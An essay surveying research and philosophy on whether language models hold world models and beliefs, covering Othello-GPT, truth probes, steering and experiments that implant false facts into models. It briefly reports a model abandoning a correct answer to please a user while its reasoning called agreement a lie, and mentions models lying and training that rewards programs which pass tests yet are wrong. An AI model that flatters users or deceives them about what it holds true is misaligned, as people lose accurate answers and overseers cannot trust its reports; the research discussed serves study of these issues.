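In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. A disc may change colour many times, so working out the position from a list of moves requires tracking the flips. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained only on such lists to predict the next legal move. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the games in the main version consisted of random legal moves, so they contained no strategy to copy. The training data also included no statement of the rules or description of the board.

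The researchers then trained probes to read each square from the network's activations as black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares. But the probes might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and worked out the board from that. To test whether the network itself used the board information, the researchers edited the activations to represent a disc as a different colour. The network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that no real game can reach. The network was therefore using the board information to predict moves.

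Memorisation can't explain this either, because there are far too many games to store. The researchers also tested this directly. Every game starts with one of four moves, and when they trained the network without any of the games that began with one of the four, it played those games just as well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board layouts in seven language models that they trained on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

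Othello-GPT refutes the general claim that a network trained on prediction can learn only which tokens go together. It doesn't show how much of the world a chatbot represents. Other researchers have also found that the network computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

### Good predictions from a bad map

A network can predict legal moves while encoding almost no information about the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified Connect Four board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, since columns are rarely full.

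The researchers therefore tested whether networks treat two routes to the same position alike, using networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A network trained only on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But when two routes led to the same corner and had the same destination, it often allowed different continuations. It scored 0.10 on this test, where a network with a perfect map would score 1. Another network, trained on random routes, scored 0.50. The researchers used the second network's directions to draw the map it implied, which contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

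The first network's bad map made it poor at handling detours. When the researchers forced a random detour at 10% of turns, only 8% of its routes stayed valid. For the network trained on random wanderings, 74% stayed valid even with detours at 75% of turns. Othello showed the same contrast: a network trained on random games passed the tests, and one trained on championship games failed them. Good players and drivers seem to visit too few positions for a network to learn the whole board or city from them.

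Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

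Yet the failure may owe more to how the researchers encoded the positions. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn which positions were next to each other, and it did so badly. They reworked the experiment, using ordinary numbers and adding noise during training. With a long context, their network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When it could see only the last few positions, it represented Newtonian forces. So prediction can lead a network to the right law, though here people who already knew the law chose the conditions.

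These were small, specialised networks. Vafa and Chang's team also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving them 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining forces poorly. The pattern was discoverable, because multiplying each known number by the squared distance from the sun gives almost the same result every time. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

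### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that teachers can test a concept with a few exam questions because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. In their notation, f* is the correct interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into right and wrong. A set of questions S is a keystone if any interpretation a person might hold that agrees with f* on S also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f* on S but not everywhere. The name refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

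The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misjudged about 28% of examples, and it failed on 40% of requests to write an example and 40% of requests to edit one. (The paper gives 0.55 for judging examples because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1.) GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

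The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers tested no people for comparison. The missing comparison is a serious gap because the argument depends on people not failing in this way. The post still expresses doubt that people would fail as often as the models did.

Mancoridis and colleagues also showed models their own examples of a concept in a new conversation and asked whether the examples fitted it. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models at applying concepts. The two reasoning models were the newest in the study, and nobody seems to have repeated it on the models of 2026. The closest later evidence comes from Arkoudas and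 Batzoglou, who found that models rejected some of their own proof steps, though most of the newer models did so less often.

### Judgement without checking

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and his colleagues make a related complaint about judgement. *The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared six models' ratings of the reliability of news outlets with ratings from experts and from people who followed the same procedure as the models. The models largely agreed with the experts, but they seemed to rely more on associations between words than on weighing what an outlet had published. The researchers use "epistemia" to mean the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc go further. They describe a language model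 as a walk through a graph of linguistic transitions and say it forms no beliefs about the world.

The evidence about news outlets is useful because it shows that two raters can agree on a verdict for different reasons. The description of a model as a walk through a graph proves much less, because it fits anything that produces one word after another, including a person typing, and leaves out what determines each step. The warning to users still holds, since a fluent answer looks the same whether or not anyone has checked it.

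### New mathematics

In 2026 models solved many problems that nobody had solved before, which they should have struggled to do if they only recombined what they had read. The LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new.

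No model could have looked up or memorised these proofs, because they didn't exist. Blind trial and error, with software to reject the failures, also seems unlikely to explain them. Terence Tao wrote that brute force was highly unlikely to have found an AI-discovered counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Most human proofs recombine known ideas, so even if these do too, "mere recombination" is not a fitting description.

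The proofs don't weaken Searle's argument, since his room could produce proofs too. They also do little to weaken the octopus argument, because mathematical terms get most of their meaning from their relations to each other, and so a link to the physical world matters least in mathematics. A model that proves a deep theorem may also still apply an ordinary concept inconsistently.

### Meaning, competence and experience

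Much of the disagreement comes from treating these arguments as if they were all about the same thing. The octopus argument and the symbol grounding problem concern meaning, that is, whether a system's words refer to anything. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish meaning from psychology with the example of someone who recites French sentences phonetically. That person has beliefs, regardless of what the sentences mean when they recite them. The parrot argument is also about meaning, though people often use it to predict that models will fail at some task.

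The claim that models only memorise is about competence, and so are the tests with taxi routes, orbits and rhymes. The evidence on competence can change, and it has moved a long way in the models' favour, though unevenly. Block's table shows that such evidence has to establish how a system gets its answers as well as how many are right.

Searle presented his Chinese room argument as one about meaning, but it persuades largely by appealing to experience, because readers imagine being in the room and not understanding the characters. The philosopher Cheryl Chen tells the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. People who say "it's raining," for example, have felt rain on their skin. No evidence of a model's competence answers this objection. But the objection counts against AI systems having epistemic commitments only if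 taking a claim to be true requires experience, as it would if believing something meant being disposed to feel that it is true.

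## Whether any state of a language model is a belief

People represent many things they don't believe, for example when they imagine or suppose them. So the record of the board in Othello-GPT's activations could be accurate without being a belief about the board. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes beliefs from other representations.

### Truth as the standard for belief

For Hofweber and colleagues, the difference is the standard of truth, which applies to beliefs but not to imagination. They grant that a language model's states may represent the world, but argue that a model with only pre-training still has no beliefs:

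1. A belief is defective if it is false, whatever benefits it brings.
2. The states of a purely pre-trained model are defective only if they make it worse at predicting text.
3. So no state of such a model is defective simply because it is false, and none of its states is a belief.

The argument applies even if the network contains a true model of the world. If a simplified and partly false model made the training text easier to predict, a network that learned it would be doing just what its training required. If the network learns a true model instead, the model's truth is useful for prediction, but the standard it has to meet is still accurate prediction.

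This argument judges every part of the network only by the final goal of training, which seems hasty. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, yet a heart that doesn't pump blood is defective, because hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Goldstein and Levinstein apply the same reasoning to networks. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, and this can give the resulting states functions, much as natural selection gave toads visual states for detecting small, dark, moving things. If Othello-GPT predicts well because its record of the board is accurate, then accuracy may be the record's function. Without some step like this, the argument would also count against human beliefs, since evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not truth.

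The case for belief is weaker for models trained on ordinary text than for those trained on Othello games. To predict a flat-Earther's next sentence, a model has to represent what the writer thinks, and the real shape of the Earth is little help. So pre-training is better at producing states that track what people write than states that track what is true. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that any beliefs a model had would be about statistical correlations between tokens. But this is the redescription fallacy again, because it infers what a state is about from the training objective alone.

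Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that pre-training can make truth a model's aim. Millions of people wrote the training text, mostly intending to say something true. Those intentions explain why so much of the text is true, and therefore why most of the model's output is too. Hofweber and colleagues reject a similar argument. They hold that someone must have chosen the text for its truth, as part of the model's purpose, because text could be largely true by accident. The example of a sincere flat-Earther supports them, because pre-training rewards a model just as much for predicting the flat-Earther's mistake as for predicting a truth.

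### What raters and proof checkers reward

Hofweber and colleagues think that later training can supply the missing standard. If raters reward truthful answers, training will favour internal states that contribute to truthfulness, and those states can be beliefs. The same may be true of a model that receives images from a camera, or one whose developers selected its training text for truth. So their argument against belief applies to base models, and they conclude that the chatbots people use might well have beliefs.

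One difficulty is that raters trying to reward true answers can only reward those they believe are true. Suppose a rater is sure that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The rater marks down a correct answer saying that the lights detect metal, and training makes that answer less likely, just as if it were false. Raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or agreeable.

Whether a state is judged by truth or by approval then depends on where its function comes from. If its function comes from the developers' intentions, the standard can be truth, because they want accurate answers and would regard the rater's mark as a mistake. If it comes from what training selected, the standard is closer to approval, because the weights changed in response to the marks, whatever the reasons for them. These views lead to different assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reversal on traffic lights.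 A state meant to win approval may have worked perfectly at turn 12, while one meant to be true either failed or had no influence on the reply.

A child who hears that the stove is cold can touch it to check, but training on ratings includes no such check unless the raters look things up. This difference weakens the reply that children also learn from adults who reward only what the adults think is true, and nobody concludes that children believe nothing.

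Training on feedback from proof checkers and running code makes a considerably better case than training on ratings that truth is the standard for a model's states, at least for states about mathematics. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones, however persuasive or confident the writing is. If a network represents a number as prime when it isn't, proofs that depend on this will fail, and training will work against whatever produced the mistake.

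Training with proof checkers and program tests has limits. A checker establishes that a theorem follows from its axioms, but not that the formal statement captures what somebody meant to prove. Tests cover only some of a program's inputs, so training can reward a program that passes them but is still wrong. Both kinds of reward apply to the finished work, so a false internal state that does not harm the result goes uncorrected. Neither teaches a model about matters outside mathematics and programming, such as how traffic lights detect cars. A model trained with these rewards and also for human approval might therefore have states that aim at truth when it does mathematics and at approval when it chats.

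### Belief as an internal representation

Representationalists, such as the American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that someone believes a claim if they have an internal state that represents it and plays the right role in their thinking and behaviour.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet five conditions philosophers have placed on representation. The models' states carry information about the world, influence what the models produce, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Llama-2, for instance, learned from text alone, and its activations arrange places in a way that matches real geography. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a poem, it activates features for possible rhymes before writing the line that leads up to them.

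This is strong evidence of representation, but it doesn't establish that any of these states functions as a belief. Llama-2 could represent where a city is but fail to use that information when answering a question that depends on it. Philosophers have proposed criteria for deciding which of a model's representations are beliefs. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists several, including that the system uses the state to produce its output.

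Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a person believes something only if they ought to give it up in the face of strong contrary evidence, which requires that they be able to. A deployed model's weights stay the same whatever anyone tells it, so nothing stored there could be a belief by this test. Its activations do change as evidence enters the context, so Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that Helton's argument may allow models to have beliefs that are active in a conversation, but no standing beliefs between conversations. That would make models very different from people, who still believe that Paris is in France while they sleep.

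### Belief as what explains behaviour

Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett, think that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and attributing them is the best way to explain it. No particular internal state is necessary on this view. Someone who wants a parcel to reach a friend and posts it to Berlin acts in a way that would work if the friend lived there. For interpretationists, believing that the friend lives in Berlin consists in showing this pattern of behaviour across many situations.

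In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether this kind of explanation works for language models. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each case had an unknown yes-or-no fact, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. For each case, they used three prompts to ask the model how likely the fact was and 13 to ask for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out.

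They then assumed that one number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. This number stands for the model's degree of belief. For decisions, they used the formula

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(p) means log(p / (1 − p)). The formula makes a yes more likely as z rises, and the constants α and β, fitted separately for each prompt, determine where the model switches from no to yes and how sharply. The researchers estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. If a model had answered every prompt without any common view behind its answers, this would have failed.

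For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much worse for weaker models. Some prompts posed the same decision in different words: act if the probability is above one third, act given that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that pays two to one. Anyone maximising the expected result should start acting at one third in each version. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet, but the strongest models hardly did.

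An interpretationist should count this as evidence of belief, but it is far from conclusive. A hospital's risk calculator would do even better, since it computes one number and compares it with a threshold, yet few people would say it believes a patient is ill. The models did this across three unrelated subjects, which no risk calculator can do. However, the prompts supplied the evidence for each case and asked for a single decision, so they didn't test whether a model maintains a claim through a long conversation or task.

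Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have robust representations, but that nobody yet knows whether they have sufficiently stable dispositions to act. Coding agents are the best evidence that they do. An agent that makes a plan, runs tests and revises the plan when they fail seems to have beliefs about the code and a desire to make it work. But its goal comes from a user's prompt, it normally starts each session without memories, and its behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions instead of one set of goals.

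They consider instability the most serious threat, because small changes in wording can change what a model does. One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation is a different agent with its own beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found some support for this when they had two models reason about a case several times and then state a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which reasoning it had written before answering. But treating each conversation as a separate agent can't explain the traffic-light conversation, where the answer changed halfway through.

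The other reply is that the model keeps the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and changes what it says without changing what it believes. This fits the traffic-light case better, since DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie. But if any change of answer could be a lie, no answer is evidence against the belief, so anyone who gives this reply needs evidence for the belief other than the model's answers.

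### Dispositions, consciousness and belief*

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and react as extraverts do, whatever the brain does to produce this. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* applies the same idea to the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. To have this belief is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, think less of a friend's taste for buying them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. Schwitzgebel calls this view superficialism because it ignores the deeper workings of the mind. An alien with a completely different brain would share the belief if it had the same dispositions.

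Feeling revolted is a conscious experience, however, and Schwitzgebel thinks such experiences are part of what people care about when they ask what someone believes. He concludes that a system without consciousness could at best be an in-between case, with only some of the features of a believer. On a stricter view, such a system has no beliefs, however well it behaves. Most scientists think that current AI systems aren't meaningfully conscious, but Schwitzgebel expects this consensus to break down, perhaps soon, and doubts that any available test could restore it. If he is right, people who hold the stricter view may never find out whether AI systems have beliefs.

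For practical purposes, Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*", with an asterisk, for belief without any claim about consciousness. A language model has a belief* that P if:

1. it consistently gives P when someone asks about it directly;
2. it often brings in P where P is relevant to something else;
3. it rarely denies P, professes ignorance of it, or denies what obviously follows from it;
4. it commonly draws obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when these matter to what it is writing;
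5. these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

The concept is close to Chalmers's quasi-belief, and its borders are deliberately vague. Schwitzgebel thought that models in early 2025 had a belief* that Paris is the capital of France, but not about less familiar matters. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first said iron and then, after listing the elements, cobalt. Current models probably wouldn't make that mistake, but the stability requirement is still a problem for them. Many of the claims that models gave up in Tang and colleagues' conversations would fail it, even though the models first explained them correctly.

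The asterisk is useful because arguments about the word can prevent any discussion of what the models do. In the comic blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica imagines a speaker who keeps replacing "beliefs" to satisfy the audience, gets as far as "pseudo-probability vectors", and runs out of time before presenting the results. Schwitzgebel suspects that people will eventually drop the asterisk. If a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left the pills, and somebody has moved them, it will be natural to say that the robot believes they are still there. In his view, this will be a change in the meaning of "belief", not a discovery that robots were believers all along.

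### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever think that philosophers should start from what users can observe instead of from a theory of belief. Their direct argument is short:

1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions, such as what the capital of France is.
2. Whatever can be relied on to get many different questions about a subject right has knowledge of that subject.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
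4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues accept that knowledge implies belief, but think a model's answers are not enough to show that it has knowledge. Someone can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. A dictionary also supplies correct information without knowing any of it.

Cappelen and Dever can answer that snow and dictionaries don't understand questions. But then their argument depends on the premise that ChatGPT does, which is much of what sceptics deny. Cappelen and Dever support this premise by pointing to the hundreds of millions of people who have talked to ChatGPT and found that it understands them. We attribute minds to other people in the same way, without examining their neurons. Yet these observations can't distinguish understanding from a good imitation, which is why Block thought it necessary to look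 inside the system. Having many observers doesn't help much if they could all be making the same mistake.

Cappelen and Dever are more convincing about errors. Children give irrelevant answers and adults ignore evidence, yet both have beliefs, so a model's mistakes don't show that it has none. They leave consciousness out of the book because they think questions about belief don't depend on it.

They also offer only a toy model of how a language model might come to believe things. Roughly, it believes a claim because it is disposed to say it, and no earlier state has to underlie the words. But if being disposed to say something were enough for believing it, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have believed in weight sensors by turn 12, and a model could hardly ever lie. An epistemic commitment requires more than this disposition, because its holder has to be able to say something without meaning it.

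### One model, two languages

Suppose that a model translates well between English and Swahili, but always answers "Canberra" when asked in English for the capital of Australia and "Sydney" when asked in Swahili. Does it believe that Canberra is the capital?

By Hofweber and colleagues' standard, whether a language model's state is a belief depends on how the model was trained. If raters checked its English answers for truth but nobody checked its Swahili ones, the state behind its English answer that Australia's capital is "Canberra" might be a belief, while the state behind its Swahili answer, "Sydney", merely reflects a mistake common in the Swahili training text. The Swahili answer would then be false, but the state behind it would not be a defective belief.

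A representationalist would look inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that language-specific parts then turn the concept into words. If our model works like this and its shared state represents Canberra as the capital, then it has the correct belief and the error arises between that belief and the Swahili answer. If it has a separate state for each language, it may have two conflicting beliefs. Researchers could test which is the case by editing the state behind the English answer and checking whether the Swahili answer also changes.

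An interpretationist would look at what the model does when, for example, a user writes in Swahili and asks it to book a trip to visit the Australian parliament. If it books a flight to Canberra, the best explanation is that it knows where the capital is and has a problem with one Swahili question. If it books a flight to Sydney, no single belief explains its behaviour in both languages. The interpretationist could say that it has different beliefs in different conversations, or that it has no belief on this subject. Smolin and Wilder's method could help by estimating z from English prompts and using it to predict answers to Swahili ones.

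For Schwitzgebel, this is an in-between case because the model meets the conditions for belief* in English but not in Swahili, and it would be a mistake to insist on a yes or no. A user can reasonably say that the model knows the capital if they speak English, but not if they speak Swahili. If belief requires consciousness, neither answer expresses a belief unless the model is conscious, and even then we can't tell from its answers alone which city it takes to be the capital.

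Cappelen and Dever's argument is the most favorable to the view that the model has beliefs. On their argument, the model knows and believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it reliably answers correctly in English. But their sketch of how models form beliefs implies that it also believes the capital is Sydney, because it is disposed to say so in Swahili. These conflicting beliefs would make the model irrational rather than arational.

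People can get into a similar position. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who hears in France that "Londres" is pretty, later moves to an ugly part of London, and concludes in English that London is not pretty. Pierre isn't illogical, because he doesn't know that the two names refer to one city. That explanation doesn't apply to our model, which could translate either answer into the other language. A user could ask both questions in one conversation and point out that the answers conflict. If the model then settled on Canberra, gave a reason, and kept using Canberra in both languages, it would be treating the two answers as incompatible claims about the same city.

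## Testing for belief inside the network and with implanted facts

A model may name Canberra as Australia's capital in English and Sydney in Swahili. The same internal state may produce both answers, or each may come from a different one, and the answers can't show which. Asking the model what it believes doesn't help much, because models hallucinate and may even lie, as the forum post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out. Some researchers test for belief more directly by looking in a model's activations for a sign that it treats a sentence as true. Others implant a false claim and check whether the model then treats it like the rest of its knowledge.

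### Reading truth from activations

To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and label each one true or false. They run every sentence through the language model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, since attention can by then have brought in information from the rest of the sentence. This gives a list of several thousand numbers for each sentence, called h. A linear probe turns that list into a probability:

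p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in h by its own coefficient in w, then adds the products and a constant, b. The function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until this value is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

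The probe never receives the words, so if it does well on new sentences, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan whether somebody thinks a claim is true. But a probe with thousands of coefficients can also memorise a small set of labels. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), which examines how 12 models represent people's beliefs, tests for this by also training probes on shuffled labels. If a probe did just as well with those, its accuracy would not be evidence about the model.

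Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. Steering tests whether the model uses it, as the edits to Othello-GPT's board did. If h contained only two numbers, each sentence would be a dot on a sheet of paper, and w would be an arrow pointing from the false sentences towards the true ones. Researchers can move a sentence's dot along that arrow while the model is processing the sentence, by replacing h with h + αw. The remaining layers then run on the altered numbers. A positive α moves the dot towards the true sentences, and a negative α moves it towards the false ones.

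Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment of this kind by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false. Marks and Tegmark compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" with and without the edit. If an edit towards falsity makes "False" more likely for many statements, the model was probably using the information the probe had detected.

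But a belief should also matter when nobody is asking about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should start recommending the newspaper. A push of the same size in a random direction shouldn't have this effect. If it does, the first push may have changed the recommendation just by damaging the model.

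### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a state counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about things the model can be expected to know. A state that marked long sentences as true and short ones as false would fail. Beliefs can be false, but researchers need to assume some accuracy to begin interpreting the state. Similarly, a traveller learning an unknown language does well to assume that the speakers are right about whether it is raining, though not about monetary policy. Researchers can't check accuracy on disputed questions, such as whether humans have free will, and these are often the ones where people would most like to know what a model thinks.

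A coherent state can't mark both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. It should also mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and it should extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent state can't mark both as true.

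A state fails uniformity if it separates true from false sentences about cities but does so in the opposite direction for sentences about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement mainly for practical reasons. A model could track truth differently for each subject and still, in some sense, have beliefs, but nobody could use a probe trained on sentences about cities to find out what it believed about medicine.

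Steering tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. If a probe reads truth almost perfectly from some layer, but editing that layer never changes what the model writes, then the layer's state is accurate but unused.

None of these requirements concerns how long a belief lasts or how it changes. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must stay stable during a conversation, though they think it may be reasonable to require this of some beliefs. A state could therefore meet all four requirements at turn 9 of the traffic-light conversation and be gone by turn 12. It might still count as a belief at turn 9, but someone with an epistemic commitment has to keep it until there is a reason to give it up.

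### Why the early probes failed

The four requirements grew out of the failure of two earlier methods for training probes. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published a way to train a probe without labels, by searching for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a sentence and its negation. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled sentences and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways.

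Azaria and Mitchell's sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When the two philosophers added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly the level of guessing. This happened even when they first trained the probes on other negated sentences.

They also argued that better engineering alone wouldn't fix the problem. In any collection of settled facts, the true sentences are also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists, and believed by most Westerners. A probe that matches the labels may have learned any of these properties instead of truth. Burns's method has the same weakness, because "most Westerners believe this" is also usually true of either a sentence or its negation, but not both.

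Later work makes the failure with negation look less damaging to the idea that models represent truth. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* reports that Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two relevant directions in activations. One separates true from false sentences in general, while the other is sensitive to whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Training a probe only on affirmative sentences doesn't distinguish the two directions, so the probe may well rely on the wrong one. Model size also seems to matter, since a comment on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that truth probes carried over to new kinds of sentence better in larger versions of LLaMA-2. The early results therefore partly reflected narrow datasets and small models.

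*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) seems to be the first study to apply all four requirements together. Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes on the residual stream (the list of numbers that the layers update for each token) and on individual attention heads (the small units that each do part of the attention computation).

Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is the evidence the use criterion requires. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads.

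The finding on uniformity is a clear advance on the early probes. It shows that a single direction works across subjects, and a linear probe is too simple to have created that by itself. But it doesn't show that the network relies only on that direction. The moderate coherence is harder to interpret, because an imperfect probe would make even a perfectly coherent model look somewhat incoherent. If the result does reflect the models, though, they are weak where epistemic commitment demands the most.

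Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play certain basic roles of a belief. This seems fair for those accounts, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks belief also requires consciousness or a standard of truth set by training.

### Whether findings inside the network are enough

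In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (2026), Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede say they think this kind of research starts in the wrong place. They mainly worry that a state could pass every test above without being a belief. When Anna accepts 11:40 for the evening despite doubting the timetable, her acceptance guides her actions, and she keeps it reasonably consistent with her other premises. She can accept claims about many subjects in this way.

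Friedman and Duede, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, distinguish acceptance from belief by how each responds to a change of circumstances. Beliefs change with the evidence but stay the same across contexts, while acceptance also changes with the practical stakes. If missing the train meant missing a funeral, Anna would stop relying on 11:40, though she would have learned nothing new about trains. A probe trained on isolated sentences like "Paris is in France" can't detect this difference because those sentences involve no practical stakes.

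Friedman and Duede add that researchers may find only the concepts they look for. Probes on Othello-GPT gave very different results when researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Similarly, "true" may not be the best label for what a truth probe has found if "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" would fit the sentences about as well. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. They therefore want researchers to begin with how models behave across many kinds of conversation.

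The best reply is that behaviour alone is a poor guide to a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an economist can learn what people think by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. But researchers can see every number in the network, reset it to exactly the same state as often as they like, and change one thing at a time, which no psychologist can do with a person.

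Part of this reply is out of date. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that models don't plan for the long term and have few ways of affecting the world. Agents now work on tasks for hours, so there is much more behaviour to study. But an agent can also act for hours on a premise it was merely told to use, and watching it for longer may not reveal this.

The two approaches can also be combined. Researchers could take a probe's reading of one claim while varying the stakes and, separately, the evidence. A reading that changed with the evidence but not with the stakes would favour belief over acceptance. Friedman and Duede could agree to this, because they grant that work on a model's internals is worth doing and deny only that it is the largest part of the explanation. They seem right that researchers have to use observations of behaviour to decide what the probes should look for.

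### Implanting a false fact

Implantation experiments come fairly close to this combination, and they also let researchers know where a claim came from. When a model gives 350°F as the baking temperature for cakes, it may be repeating thousands of recipes from its training data. If researchers implant 450°F instead, they know the source and can trace how far the claim spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts and measured what they call belief depth, the extent to which a model uses an implanted claim in related matters, maintains it under scrutiny and represents it as it represents ordinary knowledge.

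The researchers sorted the facts into four grades by how badly they conflict with what the model had learned:

| Grade | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one recent event |
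| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

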